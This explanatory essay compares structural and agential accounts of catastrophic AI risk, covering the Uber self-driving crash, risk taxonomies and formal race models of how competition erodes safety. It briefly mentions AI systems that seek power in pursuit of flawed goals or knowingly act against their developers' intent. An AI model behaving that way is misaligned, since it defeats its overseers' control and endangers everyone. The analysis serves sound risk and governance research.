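# Structural and agential explanations of catastrophic risk from AI development

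## What makes an explanation structural or agential

Structural and agential explanations are two ways to account for the danger that developing artificial intelligence (AI) might end in catastrophe. People who explain the danger structurally blame the incentives, competition and institutions that developers and governments face, and they expect most actors in the same position to take much the same risks. People who explain it agentially blame the intentions, beliefs, character or decisions of particular people and organisations. The two groups may agree on the size of the danger but want different remedies. Someone who blames competition will look for rules that bind every competitor, while someone who blames the people in charge will look for ways to restrain or replace them.

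Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control over the future. Much of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does most intellectual work at least as well as capable humans, and superintelligence, which is far more capable than any human at nearly all such work. Some researchers set a higher bar for AGI. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Google DeepMind is a frontier AI company, one of the few that build the most capable models of their time.

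### Structure and agency

Social scientists use "structure" for the lasting arrangements (rules, institutions, incentives, social positions) that limit or expand people's options, and "agency" for people's capacity to choose and act for themselves. In *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, the philosopher Sally Haslanger (2015) illustrates structural explanation with an example from another philosopher, Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to grade on a curve, with one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful final exam and gets the A. The quality of her exam does not fully explain her grade, because ten equally thoughtful exams would still have produced only one A. A complete explanation must include the curve and the fact that Mary came top. Nothing about Mary explains why the class has only one A.

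Haslanger draws from this a distinction between a position and whoever occupies it. Explanations that cite the position are more stable because they still hold when details change: with different students, there would still be one A. But they give less information about the particular event. Haslanger also uses a related distinction from the philosopher Fred Dretske, between a triggering cause, which makes a process happen now, and a structuring cause, which explains why the process leads to this result and not another.

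Soon's survey *Social structural explanation* gives another illustration, from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. Water boils in a closed flask and the flask cracks. One could explain the crack by tracing the collisions of particular molecules, or by saying that the water reached boiling point in a closed flask, which more or less guarantees a crack whichever molecules cause it. The social counterpart is an incentive that leads people to act the same way whatever they believe. Soon's example is Lisa, a feminist who dislikes housework but leaves her job because her husband earns more and childcare is expensive. An executive who fears AI but speeds up its development because rivals would otherwise set the pace would fit the same pattern.

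### The last step of the chain

The political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe brought this distinction into AI policy. Most analysts at the time sorted AI risks into misuse, where people use a system unethically or maliciously, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that both labels direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policy then concentrates on that step too, with ethical guidelines for engineers, limits on access and punishment for culprits.

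Their example is the European railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading this helped to turn a crisis into a world war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. If that reading is right, the railways contributed to the war while working as designed and without anyone misusing them.

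Zwetsloot and Dafoe then test the distinction by asking what would happen if one agent had behaved differently, for example if the malicious user had lost interest or the careless engineer had been more patient. Analysts who think in terms of misuse or accident expect such a change to reduce the chance of harm considerably. Those who take a structural perspective assume that in many situations the risk would stay basically the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

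Zwetsloot and Dafoe also separate two directions of influence. First, AI can change structures. If better data processing let one state locate another's hidden missiles and submarines, the threatened state would feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. A nuclear war that began this way need not involve any AI-controlled weapon. Second, existing structures change how people build and use AI. They quote Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from fighting at machine speed. Work knew that such weapons could fail badly, but competition might make him accept them.

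### The Uber crash

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of structures acting on AI is a traffic death. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software. But Fortune (2018) reported preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, that the sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact and that the car could not brake by itself because Uber had disabled that function. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that engineers had switched off emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and that the engineers felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving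 unit.

The evidence for that motive is weaker than their summary suggests. It comes largely from an investigation by Business Insider, whose reporters spoke to seven current and former employees and read internal documents. In November 2017 a product manager asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a planned demonstration. Two days later several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's hard braking and swerving. They said this was for safety, because sudden manoeuvres could startle other drivers and the human operator would already have taken over in a real emergency. Insiders suspected that the wish for a smooth ride played a part, and the timing fits, but the email does not establish it. The pressure on the unit is better documented. The unit had cut the crew from two operators to one, which let it log more miles, and it paid some staff bonuses for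 reaching milestones quickly.

The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), came out nine months after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article and further complicates their account. The software tracked Herzberg for 5.6 seconds but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, so the early complaints about its vision had some merit. The board named the operator, who had been looking at her phone, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak supervision of operators, and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing causes.

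The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or soften the impact, so Herzberg would probably have lived if that one person had behaved differently. But the board also described the operator's long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Another person working alone in that seat for enough nights would probably look away too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test is about the level of risk, which depended on the operator much less than the death that night did.

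The answer changes again if the agent is the company. After the crash, Uber made the manufacturer's own emergency braking available during automated driving, and the board judged that this reduced the risk. Uber could have done that earlier, whatever its rivals did. *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (Insurance Journal, 2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first. Waymo, Google's self-driving company, was competing in the same market, and no autonomous vehicle had killed a pedestrian before Uber's did. Market pressure therefore seems to explain why companies were testing immature cars on public roads better than it explains why the first such death involved Uber. A defender of the structural reading could reply that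 Uber was never in Waymo's position, because it was far behind and its unit feared closure. That is a fair reply, but it shows that the choice of explanation depends heavily on how narrowly one describes "the same position".

A company is a single agent in the market but a structure to its employees. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) locates the danger in this internal structure, arguing that AI companies can complete every safety procedure and still drift toward failure through ordinary organisational dynamics, without negligence or malice.

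### A category of risks or a way of looking

If the Uber crash was an accident with structural causes, then "structural" cannot be a third category separate from accident and misuse. Clarke and Whittlestone make this point explicitly in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, arguing that structure is first of all a perspective one can take on any risk. It therefore makes sense to ask how important structural causes are to a given risk, or how far a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other measures, but not what share of AI risk is structural.

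They still find that the perspective reveals two groups of risk, which match Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions: AI risks with structural causes, and "non-AI" risks that AI helps to cause, such as nuclear war after the loss of secure deterrents. Some cases in these groups involve no malice or incompetence. In one, competent and well-meaning people gradually hand control to AI systems because that is the only way to stay economically and militarily competitive.

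Other writers have still used "structural" as a category of risk. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists "accident, misuse, and structural risks", citing Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, distinguish misuse, misalignment (the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes (the AI causes harm without knowing it) and structural risks. They define structural risks as harms from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, where no change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented the harm.

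This looks like the 2019 test turned into a definition, but it is stricter. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked whether the level of risk would stay much the same, while the newer definition depends on whether the harm itself would still have happened. The Uber crash, their own example, probably would not count as structural under the newer definition, since an attentive operator would likely have prevented it. Shah and colleagues add that their four areas overlap and leave gaps, and that they chose them to group similar countermeasures. They set structural risks aside because these often call for new norms or institutions, which a single developer can hardly supply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a similar threefold scheme of misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, with the same warning about overlap.

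The perspective reading is more useful for understanding what drives catastrophic risk, because it recognizes that a careless operator, a negligent company and bad incentives can all contribute to a single disaster. It leaves open which of them mattered most.

### Accident, negligence and recklessness

The AI researcher David Krueger has a different objection to the old division. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he thinks that "accident" suggests something nobody could have foreseen, and so absolves developers who should have known better and in some cases did. He thinks "misuse" is also wrong because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Instead, he expects fairly selfish people to accept some risk of extinction in return for a large personal benefit. He regards the large majority of extinction-level AI risk as structural, "like climate change", though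 Clarke and Whittlestone advise against giving proportions of this kind.

Several readers disputed Krueger's account of the word "accident". John Wentworth associated it with painfully obvious risks that someone failed to mitigate, as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" sounds as if no specific person or organisation had done wrong. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep some way of distinguishing an AI that kills everyone against its makers' wishes from one that does so because they wanted it to, since newcomers often assume the latter. Krueger conceded part of Shah's point, but answered that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when the incentives push them toward less caution. He added that he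 mainly objected to treating "accident" and "misuse" as a dichotomy.

A comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post sets out a finer scale that lawyers use. The highest level is intent, where someone seeks the harm, followed by oblique intent, where they know the harm will follow as a side effect. Next is recklessness, where they know there is a chance of harm and go ahead, and then negligence, where they do not know but should have. Harm counts as an accident only if the person could not have been expected to foresee it. On this scale, the Uber crash seems to fall around negligence or recklessness. Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, reported that a manager in the self-driving division had warned executives about safety only days before the crash.

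A structural explanation does not have to excuse anyone. An agent's place on the legal scale depends on what it knew or wanted, but the result of the one-agent test depends on whether a different agent would have left the risk lower. If ten companies under the same pressure were all reckless, replacing one of them would change little. Krueger can therefore consistently call the risk structural and hold developers responsible for it.

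### Finer divisions

Two later schemes try to give structure its proper place among the other causes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, name four sources of catastrophe:

| Source | Type of cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | A terrorist designs a pathogen with AI |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Competitors deploy unsafe systems for fear of falling behind |
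| Organisational risks | Accidental | A company with a weak safety culture leaks a model |
| Rogue AIs | Internal to the AI | A system seeks power in pursuit of a flawed goal |

In an AI race, two or more actors compromise safety as they hurry to reach some level of AI first. The scheme usefully treats such races as a separate cause. Hendrycks and colleagues call all four causes "proximate", but one of their own scenarios shows that the causes act at different points in the chain. In that scenario, a race leads a company to skimp on information security, someone leaks or steals its model, and a malicious person gets hold of it, so three of the four causes contribute to the same disaster. The scheme helps identify where one might intervene, but it is much less useful for deciding which cause is the main one.

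*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) subdivides structural risk. Antecedent structural causes are pressures and norms that precede a dangerous use of AI, as when economic or geopolitical competition leads a developer to release a model before testing it properly. With antecedent AI system causes, the technology comes first and alters society, as when recommendation algorithms contribute to political polarisation. Kilian adds a class of harmful feedback loops, in which companies rush to stay ahead of one another, governments invest for national security, the investment intensifies the commercial race, and mistrust between states grows. According to Kilian, US restrictions on chip exports to China created a black market and sped up China's own chip production.

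The loops improve on a two-way scheme because they explain how a race could get worse without anyone deciding to worsen it. But Kilian holds that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, admits that sorting them is something of a chicken-and-egg problem, and grants that structural risk may be clearer as a perspective. If nearly every risk is structural in this sense, the term is too broad to distinguish one explanation from another. The narrower definition does distinguish them. Under it, an explanation is structural if it cites pressures that would push most actors in the same position the same way, and that claim could turn out to be false.

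A structural explanation could be false because individuals sometimes matter enormously. Hendrycks and colleagues recall a Soviet submarine during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, whose captain and political officer had agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it. The confrontation between the superpowers explains why the submarine came so close to launching, but not why it didn't launch.

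### Three families of explanation

Explanations of catastrophic risk from AI fall into three groups. Structural explanations attribute the risk to competition, incentives and institutions. Agential explanations attribute it to what particular people and organisations want, believe and decide, and how much power they hold. Power-struggle explanations, which come from the study of international relations, attribute it to states competing for security or dominance with no higher authority to enforce agreements.

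The power-struggle family overlaps with the other two, since it treats states both as agents with their own aims and as constrained by the system they form. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about how to combine these ideas. Wendt (1987), in *The agent-structure problem in international relations theory*, observed that even equally structural theories conflict. Neorealists take states as given and see the system as a constraint on their choices, while world-system theorists think the system produces the states themselves.

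The three families of explanation differ on whether the danger would be much the same if other people had run the frontier AI companies, other companies had reached the frontier, or other governments had ruled the leading states.

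## The structural case: how competition makes careful developers take risks

Suppose a company's engineers want six more months to test a model that they suspect is dangerous, and a rival is two months behind. If they wait, the rival will release first, perhaps with less testing. This gives them a reason to release early, even though they are competent, understand the danger and would prefer to wait. The rival's engineers can reason the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the argument to states. If both sides care enormously about building superintelligence first, they will have less time for safety research and will move resources away from it. They will also find it harder to cooperate on safety and will probably become more secretive.

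Competition can improve safety. Carmakers advertise crash-test results because buyers value their own safety. The structural argument applies to precautions that take time or reduce performance and mainly protect people other than the customer. An AI catastrophe would harm everyone, including people who never bought anything from the developer, so the market gives developers too little incentive to prevent it.

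Researchers have modeled this argument formally since at least 2013. The conclusion depends on more assumptions than people usually mention, and the models are most useful for showing what those assumptions are.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, presents a simple version of the structural case. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that neglects risk. One of them is certain to reach AGI first. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance x of coming first, where x is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, the expected harm from a shared disaster.

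Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter. If both countries hold back, each has an even chance of coming first and expects 6. If one accelerates alone, it expects 8 minus c and its slower rival expects 4 minus c. If both accelerate, each expects 6 minus c. The table gives the results for a small and a larger value of c.

| Choices | Payoffs when c = 1 | Payoffs when c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
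| One accelerates, the other holds back | 7 and 3 | 5 and 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 and 5 | 3 and 3 |

When c is 1, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if its rival holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if its rival accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 5, although both could have had 6. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians at RAND devised in 1950. When c is 3, a country does better by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back (6 instead of 5), and by accelerating if it expects its rival to accelerate (3 instead of 1). So both holding back and both accelerating are Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither country gains by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others.

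The switch happens when c passes (½ − x)(A − B), which is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival holds back. Here that is 2. Above this point, the choice depends on whether each country trusts the other to hold back. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than 2/c. That threshold falls from two-thirds when c is 3 to one-fifth when c is 10. Greater fear of disaster thus removes the temptation to cheat and reduces the trust each side needs.

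Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the costs and benefits alike, and they list this among the model's limitations. If instead one government acts as if c were 1 and the other as if c were 3, the first will accelerate whatever the second does, and the second, knowing this, will accelerate too. One unworried government is enough to produce a race, so anyone who calls AI development a prisoner's dilemma is assuming something about what at least one side's leaders believe.

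*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how worried about disaster the two sides would have to be if they were choosing between building superintelligence and not building it at all. The game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster exceeds a threshold, which is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, because nobody loses if nobody builds. In the RAND model, how bad it would be to lose does matter, because AGI arrives anyway and one side still comes second. An agreement to go carefully therefore leaves more temptation to cheat than an agreement to stop.

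A commenter on the post pointed out that leaders may also have personal reasons to hurry, since fast progress might let them live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. A leader who thinks this way will accept more risk than someone in the same job who does not.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly argues that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race also imply that a race would be extremely dangerous. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. The paper therefore calls the situation a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is the sounder strategy.

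At the other extreme, the danger may be so small that both sides are better off racing, in which case there is no dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind. In each round, two players who both develop unsafely earn more than two who both develop safely. Over the whole race, they do better by both developing safely only when the accumulated risk of disaster can exceed about 13%.

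### Racing to the precipice

These games offer only two choices, so they cannot show how far a careful developer would cut its precautions. The best-known model of AI races, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), can show this. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

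Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by d. Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the other team must choose a level just below s − d. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − d, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team will therefore overtake if

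s − d > (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = d/e, or s = 1 if d/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team could win only by dropping its safety level below 0.2, which would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2, so the second team has no reason to undercut. Had the leader chosen 0.6, the second team could have won with a safety level just under 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.3 it would get by losing. With the same lead but an enmity of 1, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.2 to be sure of winning, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

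The leader wins in both cases. The second team never builds anything, but it makes the race dangerous just by being close behind. The leader chooses total safety only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity, which is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second.

Armstrong and colleagues also examine what happens with more teams and with less information. They draw each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. The table shows the overall chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with a maximum of 2. At that setting, the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

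| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

Extra teams increase the danger here because they tend to shrink the leader's margin. When all capabilities are public, the leader's average margin over the runner-up is two-thirds with two teams and one-third with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a related result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

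More surprisingly, information can make teams more willing to take risks. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race, so it has less reason to try. Once it learns that it is weak, or that a rival is close, taking a risk looks more worthwhile.

Both effects have exceptions. If teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, adding teams reduces the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. If enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

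### Enmity as an attitude

The best-known structural model of AI risk contains an important agential variable, enmity, which is at least partly an attitude. Armstrong and colleagues treat it as something people can change by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. In the two-team example, a change in how the teams felt about each other raised the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%, while the number of teams, their abilities and the rules stayed the same.

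A developer that wants only to benefit humanity could still have high enmity, with an e close to 1, if it believes its rival would use powerful AI to set up a dictatorship. The model therefore covers well-meaning developers, and it implies that mistaken beliefs about a rival can be as dangerous as hatred.

A structuralist could reply that enmity comes from the situation, since anyone would fear losing to a rival who would then dominate them. That is partly right, because e reflects what a rival's victory would do to the loser as well as how the loser feels about it. But rivals in the same position can still differ in enmity. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), whose model also includes enmity, give the example of a new weapon that the United States is developing. Britain and Russia would both be behind, but because they have very different relations with the United States, Britain would probably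 not cut corners on safety to catch up, while Russia might.

The model also gives a mixed result on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test of changing one agent's behaviour, because one unusually careful team changes the danger a lot but can raise or lower it, depending on what its rival knows. Suppose a team that insists on total safety replaces the leader in the race with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss this case, but the outcome follows from their rules. If the second team knows about the leader's commitment, it can win with a safety level just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 20%. If the second team does not know, and keeps to the safety level of 0.2 it would choose in equilibrium, it wins and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

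### Luck, secrecy and frustrated laggards

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, which is unrealistic for research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. A measure of decisiveness, m, sets how strongly a small lead in performance affects the chance of winning. When m is 6, for instance, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the 2013 one and gives the same d/e result.

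They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. They also find that the 2013 warning about information depends on decisiveness. When rivals are told about each other's capabilities, some learn that they are far apart and compete less hard, while others learn that they are close and cut safety drastically. In the case they plot, the second effect outweighs the first only when m is above about 6. Below that, public information is safer than private information. Whether openness about AI capabilities is dangerous therefore depends on how predictable the research is, which nobody has measured well.

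Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter too, each side relies on the other's precautions and takes fewer of its own. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's choices matter more.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and colleagues, models a race that unfolds over time. Two states gradually learn more about a risky technology, and in each period they either wait or deploy some version of it. More powerful versions are more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning, the laggard waits unless it catches up. But if they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it takes the risk of deploying technology it does not yet understand. In that situation,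 a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that a larger lead always means more safety. The difference comes from what a state can do when it falls behind. In their 2013 model, the leader anticipates the threat and sacrifices just enough safety to stay ahead. In the later model, the laggard can deploy at any time and might get lucky, and if it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* suggests that falling behind also led to riskier development in that experiment, although an idealised game is weak evidence about governments.

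Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because states may then deploy versions they would otherwise have avoided. In an example from their 2022 draft where enmity is fairly low, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. When the chance is slightly higher, the laggard can be willing to wait, and the total risk falls. Safety research reliably helps only when states would have used the riskiest versions anyway. By contrast, more enmity never reduces the risk in their model.

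### When self-interest favours restraint

Critics of a pause often say that no state would accept one, because each would gain by continuing while the others stopped. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) test this claim with a model of two states that choose between racing toward superintelligence and joining a moratorium. They assume that a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while a pausing state has none. They measure the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of winning safely and, unlike Armstrong and colleagues, allow the harm to exceed the benefit.

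Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little technological uncertainty. With the paper's settings for that case, both states race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, in the world they call Trust, the states are in a stag hunt, so a mutual pause is stable if each trusts the other. Above 8.9 times, in the world they call Safe Harmony, each would pause even if its rival raced.

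A fourth world, Subversion, can appear when one state is ahead. If one state has a lead of 0.2 and losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. The laggard races, because racing raises its chance of winning from about 12% to 38%. As in Stafford and colleagues' model, the danger comes from a laggard that still has a chance of winning.

The model's main result seems right. A moratorium can be in a state's own interest even if the cost of disaster is not astronomical. But the model makes a moratorium look more attractive than it would be in practice. It assumes that a state that pauses can still win, and that if both states pause, one of them is certain to end up with safe superintelligence. A real moratorium would delay safe superintelligence and might mean giving it up. The 15% figure is also questionable, because it comes from surveys that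 asked AI researchers about bad outcomes from advanced AI in general, while the model requires the extra risk that a state takes on by racing.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks. They also cite the government AI safety institutes that followed. More recently, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. This is good evidence that people are more worried, but much weaker evidence about whether governments fear losing control more than they fear losing to a rival, and the model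 depends on that comparison.

Fudenberg and Koh ask whether companies might slow down out of self-interest. In their model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete stop to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. When the hazard is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and when the hazard is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Restraint is easier to sustain when firms are more patient or safety research is faster. It is harder when firms can hide their progress, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

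That last result runs counter to Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information. In their model each team decides once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much risk a team takes. When firms can keep responding to each other, information also lets them detect and respond to cheating. Real developers keep making new decisions, which is a reason to give the later result more weight.

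Repeated choices do not guarantee restraint, though. Abraham and colleagues extend their game so that the countries earn returns each round until AGI arrives. With the payoffs used earlier and a shared cost of 1, suppose there is a 10% chance of AGI in each round. Holding back is then stable if it earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, it must earn at least 1 more. Countries that think AGI is close will therefore find restraint harder. The careful path also seems unlikely to earn more in the meantime, at least for companies that make money by selling access to their newest models. However, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

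Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic. He argues that once a race is under way, a worse potential disaster does nothing to stop it. The first table in this section helps to explain why. If the other country is accelerating, the payoff from accelerating too is 2 higher than from holding back, both when c is 1 and when c is 3, and the difference would still be 2 if c were 1,000. The country suffers the same loss from the disaster whichever option it chooses, so the size of that loss doesn't affect its decision. In Tan's model, a worse disaster even widens the range of conditions in which rivals deploy AI at an expected loss, which he calls the "suicide region".

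Tan's argument is valid, but it assumes that when one side holds back, the chance of disaster stays the same. It also assumes that the winner gets nearly everything. Roussel and colleagues assume that holding back does change the chance of disaster, because the careful state might still win and would then build a safe AI. Fudenberg and Koh do too, because the leading firm's pace determines how far AI gets ahead of safety. Much of the disagreement is therefore over the factual question of how much one developer's caution reduces the total danger while its rivals keep going. With two leading developers, it might reduce the danger substantially. With ten at about the same level, Tan's first assumption looks closer to the truth.

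### Do the models assume the race?

A sceptic might call these arguments circular because the modellers assume a race from the start, and the objection has some merit. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) openly assumes that the teams' goal is to win a race for supremacy. Armstrong and colleagues give their teams no way to drop out. In the RAND study, one of the two countries is certain to build AGI, and Tan assumes that the rival is already accelerating.

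The objection is weaker against the claim that developers cut safety. Armstrong and colleagues assume that developers compete, but not that any of them cuts safety. In their model, the leader chooses total safety if enmity is zero, however small its lead is. Fudenberg and Koh assume even less, since their firms can stop whenever they like and sometimes do. These models do explain how people who would prefer to be careful can end up taking large risks.

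These models are less helpful for judging how much of the real danger comes from competition. In the 2013 model, the only drawback of precautions is losing ground to rivals, so a team without rivals would always choose total safety. The model therefore assumes that all risk is due to competition. A real monopolist might also take too much risk, because it was impatient or because most of the harm would fall on other people. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* tries to separate these causes by dividing the pressure to race into parts due to discounting the future, the shared hazard and the contest itself. Merging all the developers into one would remove the contest but leave the impatience, and probably much of the indifference to outsiders. So even clear proof that AI companies take reckless risks would not show that competition was the reason.

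The models also leave out where the rivalry comes from. Whether the United States and China really see each other as the rivals in the models do, and how they came to, are historical questions. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier case, the contest over intercontinental missiles in the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States built up its own force quickly. By 1961, when the US government learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Most governments that believed they were so far behind would probably have done the same, which supports the structural explanation. But the United States would not have believed it was so far behind without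 Khrushchev's bluff and the Air Force's mistaken estimates.

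## The structural case: how selection can produce catastrophe that nobody intends

The actors in a race model watch their rivals and choose how much risk to take. In a second structural argument, actors need no such foresight. Suppose some firms hand decisions to AI because their managers like new technology, and others keep people in charge out of habit. If the first group grows faster, it will make up a growing share of the economy. Eventually AI will make most business decisions, although nobody chose that for the economy as a whole. The same selection could occur among states and among AI systems.

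### How fast a small advantage adds up

Two hypothetical firms start at equal size. The careful one has people check what its AI systems do, and it grows by 20% a year. Its rival skips most of the checks and grows by 25%. After ten years the rival has about 60% of their combined business. The table shows how long the rival takes to reach larger shares, and how much sooner it would reach them if it grew by 50% a year.

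| Less cautious firm's share | Growing 25% against 20% | Growing 50% against 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 27 years | 5 years |
| 90% | 54 years | 10 years |
| 99% | 113 years | 21 years |

The careful firm keeps growing, and only its share falls. But if the less careful firm grows five percentage points faster, it still needs half a century to dominate, and laws, owners and technology would change in that time. Selection can matter soon only if carelessness brings a large advantage or firms copy each other.

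The Price equation, a general formula for how traits spread, separates these two routes:

change in average trait = Cov(growth, trait) / average growth + change within firms

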